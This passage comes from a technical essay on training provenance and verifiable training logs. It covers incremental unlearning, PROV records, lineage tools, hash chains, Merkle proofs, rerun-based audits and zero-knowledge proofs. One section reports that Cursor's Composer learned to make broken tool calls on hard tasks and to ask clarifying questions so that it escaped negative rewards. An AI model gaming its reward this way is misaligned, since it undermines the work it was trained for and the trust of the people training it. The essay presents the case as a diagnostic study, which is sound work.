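| Small images (CIFAR-10), 3,072 features | Logistic regression | About 2.6 times as fast |
| News articles (RCV1), 47,236 features | Logistic regression | About 10% faster |

The gain on the news articles was so small because their data are sparse. Each article uses a small part of the vocabulary, so most of its features are zero. Ordinary retraining skips the zeros, but PrIU's compressed matrices contain few zeros even when the data contain many, so the researchers left out the matrices and used only the straight-line approximation.

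These timings exclude the time spent collecting provenance during the original training. PrIU also uses more memory than plain retraining, about 34 times as much on the image data.

Fine-tuning a language model is the least favorable case, because it involves very many weights and small mini-batches. The adapter described earlier has 4,194,304 weights. For a linear model of that size, the uncompressed matrix for each step would have about 17.6 trillion entries. With a mini-batch of 16 examples, the matrix could be compressed to 16 components without loss, but this would still require storing 134 million numbers per step, 32 times the size of the adapter. Compression would also save no time, because going through 16 components takes as much arithmetic as going through the 16 examples.

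Even when 20% of the training examples were removed, PrIU's models had the same validation accuracy as retrained models on every dataset tested for this. Wu and colleagues also tried influence functions, which estimate the effect of a removal without rerunning the training steps. Influence functions were up to ten times faster than PrIU-opt but much less accurate. On a dataset of heartbeat recordings, they produced a model with 74.34% accuracy, compared with 82.78% for both PrIU-opt and retraining.

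That comparison puts influence functions at a disadvantage. The method was designed for removing one example, and Wu and colleagues had to extend it to remove deliberately corrupted examples that made up a fifth of the dataset. The result is good evidence against using influence functions for bulk deletion, but we can infer little from it about how well they would estimate the effect of one interaction.

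### Training as a database query

Wu and colleagues derived the annotated training rules by hand. *ProvQML* (Akinwale and Lee, 2026) uses a database engine to derive them instead. It expresses training as a recursive SQL query, which repeatedly reads its own previous output.

The query keeps a table with one row per feature, containing the current weight and an iteration number. In each iteration it does three things:

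1. It joins the weights with the training data and adds up the products to get a prediction for each example.
2. It compares the predictions with the correct answers and adds up the errors to get a gradient for each feature.
3. It computes the new weights and raises the iteration number by one.

The sums in the first two steps normally hide what each example contributed. ProvQML rewrites the query to keep these details. For each training example, the local provenance contains the prediction, the example's contribution to the gradient and the total gradient at that iteration. The global provenance collects these records from all iterations.

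Akinwale and Lee illustrate this with an analyst at a bank whose loan model seems to favor one racial group. The final weights don't show why, since the weight for race is among the smallest. The analyst needs to know which past cases moved the weights to their final values. The first person in the data is 46, and the correct answer is approval. With every weight at its starting value of 0.01, the weighted sum is 18.33, so the model predicts approval with a probability of almost exactly 1. That person's contribution to the gradient for age is therefore only −0.0000005, while the total over everyone is 288.

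ProvQML stores numbers where PrIU's theory has tokens, which limits what analysts can learn from its records. For the opening example, such a record would show that a moved the weight by 0.2 and b moved it by 0.32, which together account for the full change of 0.52. But removing a's entry leaves 0.32, while retraining without a gives 0.4, because b's entry describes a step taken from a weight that a had already changed. Akinwale and Lee suggest that analysts could use the records to find influential examples without retraining the model. The records give each example's direct contribution exactly, but ranking examples by leave-one-out effect would take further calculation or a replay.

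### What ProvQML costs

The global provenance has one row for each feature of each example in each iteration. Over 100 iterations, the maximum in the experiments, this comes to far more data than the training set:

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Rows per iteration | Rows over 100 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BikeSharing | 17,000 | 13 | 226,000 | 22.6 million |
| SpamBase | 4,600 | 57 | 262,000 | 26.2 million |
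| Income | 1.7 million | 10 | 17 million | 1.7 billion |
| WebSpam | 350,000 | 138 | 29 million | 2.9 billion |

The model that comes out of the Income data has ten weights, so each weight would have 170 million rows of provenance behind it.

To save memory, ProvQML keeps only the latest iteration's records loaded. Apache Spark, the distributed computing system ProvQML runs on, can recover earlier records from its log of how it computed them. The older provenance is therefore partly lazy, in Cheney and colleagues' sense.

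Akinwale and Lee measured ProvQML's overhead against Radlog, a system that trains the same models without recording provenance. The gap was largest for logistic regression on all 57 features of SpamBase, which took 272.8 seconds with ProvQML, about five times the 54 seconds it took with Radlog. They couldn't get Radlog working on their cluster, so they ran the comparison on one machine with 16 GB of memory. The two systems also differ in other ways, so provenance may not account for the whole gap.

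Memory was the harder limit. Income and WebSpam each needed more memory than a single machine had. On a cluster of seven machines with 192 GB each, ProvQML completed 100 iterations on only a quarter of WebSpam. With two or three machines, the larger Income runs also failed.

All five kinds of model in these experiments were linear or nearly linear, and the largest had 138 features. Every iteration used the full dataset. Akinwale and Lee leave neural networks to future work, as Wu and colleagues did six years earlier.

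### Why nonlinear layers break the algebra

Each layer of a deep network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and usually applies a nonlinear function as well. Annotated matrices can be multiplied, including those in the product BA in a LoRA adapter, but the nonlinear functions make provenance difficult to carry through the network.

One of the most common is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose that a one-weight model predicts max(0, wx), and that w starts at 0.1. Training uses interaction c, with input 4 and desired output 0, and then interaction d, with input 1 and desired output 2. The loss and learning rate are the same as before. There are four possible runs:

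| Interactions used | Final weight |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| c only | −0.06 |
| d only | 0.29 |
| c and d | −0.06 |

When c comes first, it pushes the weight below zero. The model then outputs 0 for d's input, and the gradient there is also 0, so d doesn't change the weight. Without c, d would raise the weight by 0.19.

The polynomial 0.1 − 0.16c + 0.19d − 0.19cd fits these results. Any result that depends only on which of n interactions are present has such a polynomial, with at most 2ⁿ terms, so an exact expression exists even for a deep network. But these coefficients came from running all four versions of the training. In the linear model, carrying the tokens through a single run produced the coefficients. ReLU prevents this because we can't tell from a single run what would have happened if the ReLU's input had been on the other side of zero.

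PrIU's straight-line method doesn't fix the calculation, even though ReLU consists of two straight lines. With both interactions present, the record would place d on the flat line. Removing c while keeping that record gives a final weight of 0.1 instead of the correct 0.29. The method works for logistic regression because neighboring segments of a smooth curve have nearly the same slope, but ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero.

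One could also keep each undecided comparison, such as [wx > 0], as a new provenance token, as Amsterdamer and colleagues did for database totals. But a network would need a new token for every ReLU unit on every training example at every step, and the later comparisons would contain the earlier ones. Language models also use functions with exponentials and division, including the softmax that turns their final scores into probabilities. PrIU can approximate a softmax over a handful of classes with linear pieces on a grid, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a language model's softmax has tens of thousands of inputs, one for each token in its vocabulary.

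### Approximating the gradients instead

Two of PrIU's authors soon took a different approach to general models. Wu, Dobriban and Davidson (2020), in *DeltaGrad*, gave up annotations altogether. Their method stores the weights and the average gradient from every step of the original training. After a removal, it retraces the steps and estimates each new gradient from the stored one:

new gradient ≈ stored gradient + H × (new weights − stored weights)

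H is an estimate of the loss's curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. The method then computes the removed examples' gradients exactly and subtracts them. Every few steps, it computes a full gradient from the data to keep the errors from building up.

For bowl-shaped losses with a single lowest point, Wu and colleagues proved that DeltaGrad's error shrinks faster than the fraction of data removed. On the news articles, where PrIU had gained only 10%, DeltaGrad was up to 6.5 times as fast as retraining. With mini-batches, however, the guarantee contains another term that shrinks only with the fourth root of the mini-batch size, so going from 16 examples to 10,000 cuts it by a factor of five.

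Neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses. For a two-layer network that recognized handwritten digits, DeltaGrad computed the full gradient throughout the first quarter of training, at least every second step after that, and wherever a check suggested that the bowl-shape assumption failed locally. It was about 1.4 times as fast as retraining. For ResNet, a much deeper image network, the researchers froze everything except the last layer, which brought back the simpler, bowl-shaped case.

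Recording a nonlinear calculation is easier than doing algebra with it. In *Provenance-Enabled Explainable AI*, Zhang, Zhou and Ujcich (2024) build a graph of every operation a model performs on an input, including ReLU, and record each operation's input and output values. They use the graph to explain individual outputs by changing one input feature at a time and recomputing only what that feature can affect. For one text classifier with more than 50,000 input features, an ordinary tool would have needed over 30 hours to test them all. Across their case studies, the graph cut the computation needed for these explanations by up to five orders of magnitude.

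Zhang and colleagues record how a trained model computes its output, not how it was trained. A graph of a training run would be just as faithful, but it would lose the main shortcut, which is recomputing only what a change affects. Changing one input to a trained model may leave most of the calculation untouched, but removing an early interaction from training usually changes the weights that every later step starts from.

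### When examples affect each other's steps

So far, one interaction has affected another only through the weights. Widely used training methods add more direct links.

Adaptive optimizers adjust the size of each step according to past gradients. An early one, AdaGrad, divides each gradient by the square root of the sum of all squared gradients so far. Suppose two interactions have gradients of 3 and 4 for some weight. The size of the second step is 4/√(3² + 4²) = 0.8 times the learning rate. Removing the first interaction would increase it to 4/√(4²) = 1 times the learning rate, even if the second gradient stayed the same. Adam, the usual choice for language models, works similarly but uses running averages.

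PrIU could postpone its division because the size of a mini-batch becomes a known whole number once someone chooses which examples to remove. AdaGrad's divisor contains gradients, which depend on the weights at every earlier step, so choosing the examples isn't enough to determine the divisor.

Normalization can have the same effect. Batch normalization, common in image networks, rescales the values inside the network using their average and spread across the mini-batch, so each example's output depends on the other examples in it. Language models mostly normalize each text position separately, which avoids this link but still involves a square root and a division. Some reinforcement learning methods link examples again by scoring each response against the average of its group. A response with a reward of 0.7 counts as a success if the group averages 0.5, but as a failure if it averages 0.9.

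Gradient clipping, which scales down a mini-batch's combined gradient when it exceeds a limit, is another such link. One interaction with an unusually large gradient can push the combined gradient over the limit and shrink the contributions of the other interactions in its mini-batch.

### The lineage of a late weight

Lineage only lists inputs, so it needs none of this algebra, but the list is nearly useless for a trained network. Each gradient depends on the whole network, so after a few steps almost every trained weight depends on every example used so far. Akinwale and Lee note that the same is true of their much smaller models, where the provenance of any final parameter includes all the training examples in all the iterations.

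In the experiment by Paula and colleagues, the lineage of a typical weight would contain about 500 examples after the first stage and about 1,500 after the third. For Cursor's Composer, it would contain every interaction from every training cycle. Because the lineage is the same for nearly every weight, it can't help distinguish one weight or behavior from another.

### What a training log can state exactly

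The lineage of a single step is much more informative. Let U₁ and U₂ stand for complete optimizer steps, with all their nonlinear functions, running averages and normalization inside. The checkpoint after two steps is

U₂(U₁(start; a); b)

Knowing that a entered the first step and b the second doesn't require algebra inside U₁ or U₂. The same holds for a deep network with thousands of examples per step. A correct log can record exactly which examples entered which step, in what order, and which checkpoint came out. It can also include the learning rate and each example's gradient at the time, though with an adaptive optimizer those gradients no longer add up to the weight change.

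Some firm conclusions don't require retraining. A checkpoint saved before the first training step that used an interaction can't have learned anything from it. If users complain about flattery and an older checkpoint flatters just as much, interactions that entered training after that checkpoint didn't start the problem. If no step used an interaction, removing it from the training data would leave every step unchanged, provided it didn't affect which other records were used.

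The log doesn't show how large an interaction's effect was. For the opening model, we could calculate this from the polynomial, but for a deep network we can only get the exact size from a replay.

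## What lineage tools record about training

Developers who want to log training steps can use PROV, a general vocabulary for provenance, instead of inventing a format. The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines the vocabulary, and several machine-learning tools use it.

### The PROV model

PROV describes the world in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is anything with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, an organization or a piece of software that bears some responsibility for what happened. Seven core relations connect them:

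| Relation | Example from training |
|---|---|
| used | An update read a training record |
| wasGeneratedBy | A checkpoint came out of an update |
| wasInformedBy | An update used the output of a filtering job |
| wasDerivedFrom | A checkpoint developed from an earlier one |
| wasAttributedTo | An interaction came from a certain user |
| wasAssociatedWith | The training software ran an update |
| actedOnBehalfOf | The software ran it for the developer |

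When something changes, PROV can treat the result as a new entity. In one of W3C's examples, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge are two entities, and the drive between them uses the first and generates the second. This suits training because an optimizer step overwrites the weights, but a PROV record can still refer to the weights before and after the step as separate checkpoints.

Suppose that a user's correction turns version 7 of their adapter into version 8. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) writes its examples in a notation called PROV-N, in which the main part of the record would look like this:

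```
wasAttributedTo(ex:interaction201, ex:user)
used(ex:prepare, ex:interaction201, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:record201, ex:prepare, -)
used(ex:update8, ex:record201, -, [prov:role="training record"])
used(ex:update8, ex:adapter7, -, [prov:role="starting weights"])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:adapter8, ex:update8, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:adapter8, ex:adapter7)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:update8, ex:trainer, ex:recipe)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:trainer, ex:developer)
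```

A full file would first declare each entity, activity and agent. The dashes stand in for the times, which are optional. The update used both the training record and the starting weights, and the roles distinguish them. The last item in the association, ex:recipe, is a plan, PROV's term for the steps an agent meant to follow. Here it would be the training script and its settings.

No line states that adapter 8 was derived from record 201. W3C explains the difference between use and derivation with a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting activity used the paint, but we wouldn't normally say that the painting was derived from it, because derivation also requires some influence. Likewise, interaction d in the earlier ReLU example went through a training step without changing the weight. A PROV record could correctly state that the step used d, but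 not that the new weight was derived from d.

W3C does not specify how to establish a derivation. If a tool automatically writes "wasDerivedFrom" for every record in a mini-batch, the label implies an influence that nobody has measured.

### How much detail the tools capture

PROV can describe a whole training run or a single example. Most tools stop well above the single example:

| Tool | What it is | Finest unit it normally records |
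|---|---|---|
| MLflow, DVC | Trackers for experiments and data versions | Dataset version, model version and settings |
| MLflow2PROV | A converter from MLflow to PROV | Run, with its code version |
| OpenLineage | An open standard for data pipelines | Dataset, or optionally a column |
| yProv4ML | A PROV library for large training runs | Epoch (one pass over the training data) |
| PROV-ML | A version of PROV for scientific models | Mini-batch timings and losses |
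| Tribuo | A machine-learning library in Java | Dataset |
| LIMA | A lineage tracer inside a machine-learning system | Single matrix operation |
| MMlib | A library for saving and recovering models | One update and its whole dataset |

Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* that MLflow, DVC and similar trackers don't readily handle details such as preprocessing steps. They used yProv4ML to save those steps too, then rebuilt a simple linear regression in a spreadsheet from the record alone. MLflow2PROV adds code history from Git, but it can't recover details that MLflow never logged. OpenLineage can trace individual columns, which doesn't help much here because one column may hold every user's conversations.

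In *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) describe yProv4ML, a library that groups its records by experiment, run, stage and epoch. They used it while training models of up to 1.4 billion weights on about 800,000 patches of satellite images. Because an epoch covers the whole training set, the record can't single out one patch. One provenance file took up 39.82 MB when every measurement was stored as text. Moving the measurements into formats designed for numbers cut the total to between 2 and 3 MB. Padovani and colleagues call the overhead minimal but give no timings.

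Souza, Azevedo and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Provenance in the Lifecycle of Scientific Machine Learning*, tested PROV-ML on an oil and gas project, using a cluster with 946 graphics processors. They measured a slowdown of less than 1% from tracking. Their sample queries retrieve how long each mini-batch took and which range of seismic images a training set came from, but not which images were in a given mini-batch.

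Records kept in a separate tracker can also become disconnected from the model they describe. *Tribuo* (Pocock, 2021) avoids this by storing provenance inside the model object. The provenance includes the number of training examples, the transformations applied to them, the training settings, the random seeds and a hash of the data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the data changes. Someone who has the complete dataset can use it to confirm that the dataset is the right one, but it doesn't help a user who has only their own conversation. Pocock argues that the overhead is low because the provenance objects are small, but doesn't measure it.

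### Recording every operation

LIMA goes into much more detail. Phani, Rath and Boehm (2021), in *LIMA*, built it into Apache SystemDS, a machine-learning system, to log each operation and its inputs. If a program adds tables A and B and then multiplies the sum by B, the log has four entries:

1. Read A.
2. Read B.
3. Add 1 and 2.
4. Multiply 2 and 3.

The entries also include settings and random seeds, so software can use the log to recompute any intermediate result. Phani and colleagues had wanted something like this since users reported that a text classifier gave different results in production than in development. The developers spent nights looking for causes such as rounding errors. The production software was passing settings incorrectly, so the classifier ran on its defaults. Comparing two lineage logs would have made this much easier to find.

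Such logs can become very large. Phani and colleagues consider 200 epochs on 10 million rows, with 32 rows per mini-batch and 1,000 operations per step. This training run has 62.5 million steps and 62.5 billion operations, so at 64 bytes per entry, the log would be 4 TB. Because nearly every step repeats the same operations, LIMA stores the pattern once and adds a single entry per step, with any new seeds, which reduces the log to 4 GB.

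Storing repeated patterns once also reduces the slowdown from tracing. In a test with 40 operations per mini-batch, basic tracing caused a large slowdown for mini-batches of 2 or 8 rows and a moderate one from 32 rows upward. With the repeated patterns stored once, the slowdown was moderate at 2 rows and negligible from 8. Nikolic's *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2021 Paper* describes an independent check of LIMA's experiments, which produced similar performance figures for all but one.

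LIMA records operations in detail, but not the people or conversations behind the data. Its log might show that a step used rows 33 to 64 of a shuffled table. Someone with the seed could repeat the shuffle and identify those rows. Because LIMA starts from a finished input file, its log wouldn't show which user a row came from or which rows an earlier program had left out.

### Saving the recipe instead of the weights

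MMlib can save the instructions for producing a model instead of the model itself. Strassenburg, Tolovski and Rabl's *Efficiently Managing Deep Learning Models in a Distributed Environment* gives the example of electric cars, each with its own regularly updated battery model. If a battery fails, engineers may need the exact version of the model that was running at the time.

For each update, MMlib saves the training code, the software and hardware details, the training data, the optimizer's state and a reference to the previous model. To recover a model, it first recovers the previous one and then repeats the training. This may mean going back through many updates to the last full copy.

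Whether this saves space depends mostly on the dataset's size. For ResNet-152, a 242 MB image model, the recipe took up to 70% less storage than the weights and was up to 15.8% faster to save. For MobileNetV2, which is about 14 MB, the recipe took about 72 MB, nearly all of it training data.

A personalized adapter could fall in between. The adapter described earlier takes up 8.4 MB. If it was trained on 500 interactions of 5,000 tokens each, the text would take up about 10 MB uncompressed, at roughly four bytes per token. The recipe might save little space, but a developer would still need it to replay the training.

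An exact replay also requires the computer to do its arithmetic in the same order. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Phani and colleagues warn that results rebuilt from LIMA's logs may differ slightly for this reason. Strassenburg and colleagues forced three image models to use repeatable operations. The two larger models slowed only slightly, but for the smallest, ResNet-18, the gradient calculation took more than twice as long.

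### A record that reaches one interaction

MMlib does keep every training example, but in one compressed file with no history for each example. To trace a single interaction, a developer would need to record:

- **An identifier and a hash.** The identifier links the interaction to later records, and the hash shows whether anyone has changed its text.
- **The consent state.** This shows whether the user allowed training at the time, and when that changed.
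- **Every filter and reward step.** For each one, the record gives the result and the version of the code that produced it.
- **The batch and step numbers.** These show which interactions shared an update and in what order the updates happened.
- **The random seed.** A replay needs it to repeat random choices made during training.
- **A reference to the optimizer's state.** This preserves the running averages carried over from earlier steps.
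- **The parent and child checkpoints.** These are the weights before and after the step.

The first three items need a row for every interaction, including those that never reach training. If software splits a message into components, as Li and colleagues do, each component needs its own row. Here is a small example, without the hashes, times and code versions:

| Interaction | Consent | Valid tool call? | Reward | Step |
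|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Given | Yes | +1 | 1 |
| 202 | Given | No, discarded | None | None |
| 203 | Withdrawn | Not checked | None | None |
| 204 | Given | Yes | −1 | 2 |

A second table describes the steps. To keep the example short, each mini-batch has one interaction:

| Step | Batch | Seed | Optimizer state | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 4817 | s₀ | v7 | v7.1 |
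| 2 | 204 | 9032 | s₁ | v7.1 | v8 |

A backward query finds the interactions that went into a checkpoint, such as v8. It looks up the step whose child is v8, step 2, and collects interaction 204. It then repeats the search from that step's parent, v7.1, which adds interaction 201 and leads to v7. Continuing would collect everything behind v7 too, and the list would soon be too long to help. A sensible stopping point is the last checkpoint that didn't show the behavior being investigated.

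A forward query traces an interaction to the training steps and checkpoints that followed from it. Interaction 201 entered step 1, so it's part of the history of v7.1, v8 and every checkpoint trained from them. If the developer also logs which checkpoint produced each response, the query can continue to the responses that users saw. Interaction 202 never entered a step, and the first table shows why.

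The tables wouldn't take up much space. For the million interactions per cycle in the earlier Composer illustration, records of 500 bytes each would total 500 MB, compared with about 20 GB for the five billion tokens of text. The optimizer's state is much larger, but a developer could save it every so often and replay the steps in between. A harder problem is that the developer could edit the tables afterward, so outsiders might want tamper-evident logs or proofs of training.

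### Broken tool calls at Cursor

One of Cursor's training problems makes a good test for this record. Composer works partly through tool calls, such as requests to read a file or run a command. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward. The team fixed the problem by including invalid calls as negative examples.

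A simplified example shows how training could encourage broken calls without learning from any. Suppose that on a hard task, the model makes a proper attempt 95% of the time and a broken call 5% of the time. One proper attempt in five succeeds. A success earns a reward of +1 and a failure earns −1, so proper attempts average −0.6. Training discards the broken calls, so they don't affect the weights.

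Each failure makes proper attempts less likely and, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%, makes broken calls more likely. Under a basic RL rule with a learning rate of 1, a single failure raises the probability of a broken call from 5% to about 5.5%. Successes lower it again, but failures are four times as common. Once broken calls also receive −1, they do worse than the average attempt, and training makes proper attempts more likely again.

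Even an accurate list of the examples used to train this model would not show the cause. It would contain failed attempts with negative rewards, which look reasonable, and no broken calls.

The fuller record has a row for each discarded call. Counting those rows by checkpoint would show that broken calls became more common from one version to the next. If the record also described the tasks, it could show that the increase was mostly on difficult ones. Neither pattern would prove that the filter was responsible, since a faulty software release could also break tool calls. But the filter is listed in each row, so the team would know which rule to examine.

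Cursor's Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The clue to this problem would be in the reward steps, not the filter results. Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and then changed the reward.

### Asking why something is missing

Database users have a similar problem with absent rows, the subject of why-not provenance and of Chapman and Jagadish's *Why not?* (2009). One method looks for the operation that excluded the row:

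1. Find a stored row that could have led to the missing result.
2. Follow it through the query, one operation at a time.
3. Stop at the first operation that receives the row, or something derived from it, but passes nothing on.

Researchers call that operation "picky". Interaction 202 passes the consent check but not the validity filter, so the validity filter is the picky operation. The same method can explain why a whole class of interactions is missing. At Cursor, asking why no mini-batch contained a broken tool call would have led to the rule that discarded those interactions.

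Another approach is to ask why the row is among those the query left out. A developer can make this easier by saving discarded interactions in a separate table, where ordinary provenance can show how each one got there.

Finding the first picky operation doesn't always explain how to get a row back. For interaction 203, that operation is the consent check. If the user allowed training again, the validity filter might still discard the interaction, but the record doesn't show whether it would because that check never ran. Running every check on every interaction would provide the missing results, but it would also mean processing the conversations of people who had opted out.

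## When an outsider can check the record

A training log can help a developer's own engineers even if nobody else trusts it. A user, an auditor or a regulator needs reasons to believe it, and there are four separate things to believe:

| Property | Example of a failure | What can secure it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Someone deletes a row after a complaint | Linked hashes, if an outsider keeps a copy of the latest one |
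| Complete | A conversation entered training, but nobody logged it | An exact rerun of every step, though only for records that changed the weights |
| True of this checkpoint | The log describes some other model's training | A rerun of training steps, or a cryptographic proof of them |
| Intelligible | The rows are accurate, but an auditor can't tell which ones led to a checkpoint | Shared identifiers and software that searches by them |

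A log can have any of these properties without the others. An invented log, for example, can be unaltered and easy to read.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash from SHA-256, a common hash function, is 32 bytes long however much data it covers, and in practice nobody can find two inputs with the same one. In a hash chain, each hash covers a row of the log together with the previous hash. For the four interactions in the earlier example log:

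- h₁ = H(row 201)
- h₂ = H(h₁, row 202)
- h₃ = H(h₂, row 203)
- h₄ = H(h₃, row 204)

If the developer later changes the consent state in row 203 from "Withdrawn" to "Given", the row no longer matches h₃. Correcting h₃ makes h₄ wrong, so the developer has to recompute every later hash too. This is quick, so a chain that only the developer holds offers little protection. But if an auditor already has a copy of h₄, the recomputed chain will end in a different value and the auditor will know that something changed.

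Checking one row against h₄ means working through all the rows after it. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter by combining hashes in pairs. Let a, b, c and d be the hashes of rows 201 to 204. Then ab = H(a, b), cd = H(c, d), and the root of the tree is H(ab, cd). The developer publishes only the root. To prove to a user that interaction 204 is in the log:

1. The developer gives the user row 204 and two hashes, c and ab.
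2. The user hashes the row to get d.
3. The user combines c and d to get cd.
4. The user combines ab and cd, and compares the result with the published root.

The user sees nobody else's row. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so a log of a million rows takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Each row should include a random number. Otherwise a user could guess what a neighboring row contains, hash the guess and compare it with the hash in the proof.

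A sorted tree can also prove that something is absent. Suppose a second tree contains only the interactions used in training, in numerical order. If interactions 201 and 204 are next to each other in this tree, 202 and 203 can't be in it. Someone with access to the whole tree must confirm that it is in order. Even then, the proof doesn't show that interaction 203 wasn't used in training, because the developer could have trained on it without adding it to the tree.

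### Audit trails

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) build a broader record on a hash chain. Small pieces of code attached to the training and serving software send events to a log that only accepts additions. People add their own entries, with their reasons, when they approve a release, waive a rule or vouch for a dataset. Unlike a list of training data, such a trail could have shown who approved the launch of OpenAI's April 2025 update and what they had written about the expert testers' doubts.

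Events in the log carry identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so an auditor can pull out the history of one model and compare two versions. Companies that won't share raw logs with each other can exchange signed references and hashes instead.

Ojewale and colleagues wrote a Python library to demonstrate the idea. It records the start and end of fine-tuning and each epoch, evaluation and checkpoint. It records each dataset as a single entry, with its number of rows and optionally a hash. To trace one interaction, a developer would have to add events for interactions and training steps. The researchers expect the overhead to be modest but don't measure it.

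Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, did measure the time a similar log takes. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 for adding it to an ordinary list. In the longest log tested, with 100,000 events, recording took about 39 microseconds per event and checking the entire chain took 1.21 seconds. At those rates, the million interactions in the earlier Composer illustration would take about 39 seconds to record and 12 to check, in a five-hour cycle. AuditWeave can also start from a conclusion and list all the events behind it, which took 0.11 seconds even when those events made up the whole log.

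In each of 2,000 trials, Nakrani edited, moved, deleted or inserted an event in a finished log, and the check caught every change. But AuditWeave relies on people to record events honestly. If a developer trains on a conversation and never logs it, the chain has no gap and the check still succeeds.

Signed receipts would help a little. If users got one for each conversation, they could later demand to see the matching row. But a receipt would prove only that the conversation took place, and the row could still be wrong about what happened to that conversation in training.

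### Repeating part of the training

Connecting a log to a checkpoint requires redoing at least some of the arithmetic. Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as a way for developers to show that a model was theirs, and called it proof-of-learning. The developer saves checkpoints during training, along with the data used between them. A verifier reruns some of the training between checkpoints and compares the results with the saved ones. Other researchers later showed that a forger could pass such checks with less work than honest training takes.

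Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal, which was to verify what data produced a model even if the developer spends more computation on a false log than the original training took. The developer commits to a random seed before training, which fixes the order of the data. The verifier can then test whether each checkpoint shows signs of the data that supposedly came just before it. The test uses a simple measure of memorization:

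memorization of an example = average loss on unseen examples − loss on this example

In experiments with GPT-2 and with Pythia models of up to a billion weights, average memorization was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the examples, then faded. If a log places examples in a segment but memorization of them doesn't jump there, the log is probably false. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original training run. But Choi and colleagues accept that any check that uses much less computation than retraining is almost certain to miss a false log that differs from the truth in only a few examples, which would include a log that is wrong about a single interaction.

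The rounding differences described earlier also affect honest reruns. *Hawkeye* (2026) traces them to different hardware, or even different scheduling on the same hardware. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh's 2024 method rounds intermediate results so that these differences don't build up. *Verde* (2025) describes a library of operations that give identical results on different hardware, including all those needed for the Llama family of language models. In the Verde protocol, at least two servers run the same training. If they disagree, the protocol narrows the dispute to one training step and then to one operation within it. This takes at least twice as much computation as training once, but less than ten times as much.

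*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by checking only a sample of the training. Its system, AFTUNE, is for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model whose weights they aren't allowed to see. The provider divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps, and sends the customer hashes of the numbers that enter and leave each block. The customer later chooses blocks to check. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the provider can't tamper with, reruns those blocks and reports only whether the results match the hashes.

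On models with 8 and 14 billion weights, recording made full fine-tuning take 11% to 36% longer and LoRA fine-tuning 13% to 17% longer. Storage is the larger burden. With LoRA on the smaller model, the saved numbers took up about 115 GB for 2,048 examples, or 56 MB each. At that rate, 500 interactions from one user would need 28 GB.

AFTUNE relies on the customer to supply the training data and keep a hash of it. This suits a personal adapter, since the user has their own history to compare. When many users share a model, none of them has the full dataset, so an auditor with access to everyone's records would have to take the customer's role.

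Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested how often spot-checks catch cheating, using small models of up to 500,000 weights. The developer publishes a Merkle root of the checkpoints after each epoch, and a verifier reruns ten random segments of 50 steps each. This caught every run in which half of the training was fake, but missed 31% to 49% of runs in which only a tenth was fake. The researchers calculated that checking 29 segments would catch at least 95% of runs with a tenth faked. The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as one retraining, mostly because the verifier also trains a model for comparison.

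### What a rerun can show about one interaction

If the log places an interaction in a certain step, an auditor can rerun that step. Confirming that a conversation was never used is much harder, because a hidden use could be in any step. An auditor who reruns a random 10% of the steps has a 10% chance of finding a single hidden use. With 100 hidden uses in separate steps, the chance of finding at least one is over 99.99%. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch large-scale cheating, but a poor way to find out whether one user's conversation was used. Nguyen and colleagues put the chance of detecting a single altered segment at 1.5% to 12%.

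The rerun also has to be precise. Nguyen and colleagues accept small mismatches because of rounding. For their image classifier, the permitted error ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved during a segment. Each segment used 6,400 examples, so leaving one out would almost certainly go unnoticed. Verde's method of making the arithmetic identical in every run would avoid this problem but require more computation.

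Even an exact match doesn't prove that the log is complete. In the earlier example of two users who submitted the same correction, a log that listed only one of the corrections would lead to the same weight. A rerun would also match if the log left out interactions that a filter discarded, such as Cursor's broken tool calls, which entered no training step.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Someone who reruns training needs the data and the weights, which developers usually want to keep private. With a zero-knowledge proof, anyone can check a training step without seeing either. The developer first publishes commitments, which fix the data and weights without revealing them, much as a hash does. The developer then proves mathematically that the training step, applied to the committed data, turned one committed set of weights into the next.

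Proofs of training take a lot of computation to produce. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *zkLLMPoT* that early practical systems handled only simple models such as logistic regression. A later system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes per training step on an image network called VGG-11.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied such proofs to LoRA fine-tuning of language models with 3 to 13 billion weights. For one step on one example, the proof took between 122 and 249 seconds on a single graphics processor, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than 4 seconds. For the smallest model, the proofs and commitments for one pass through a user's 500 interactions, one at a time, would take about 39 hours on that processor. A million interactions would take almost nine years, so Cursor could not prove each five-hour cycle this way without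 an enormous amount of hardware.

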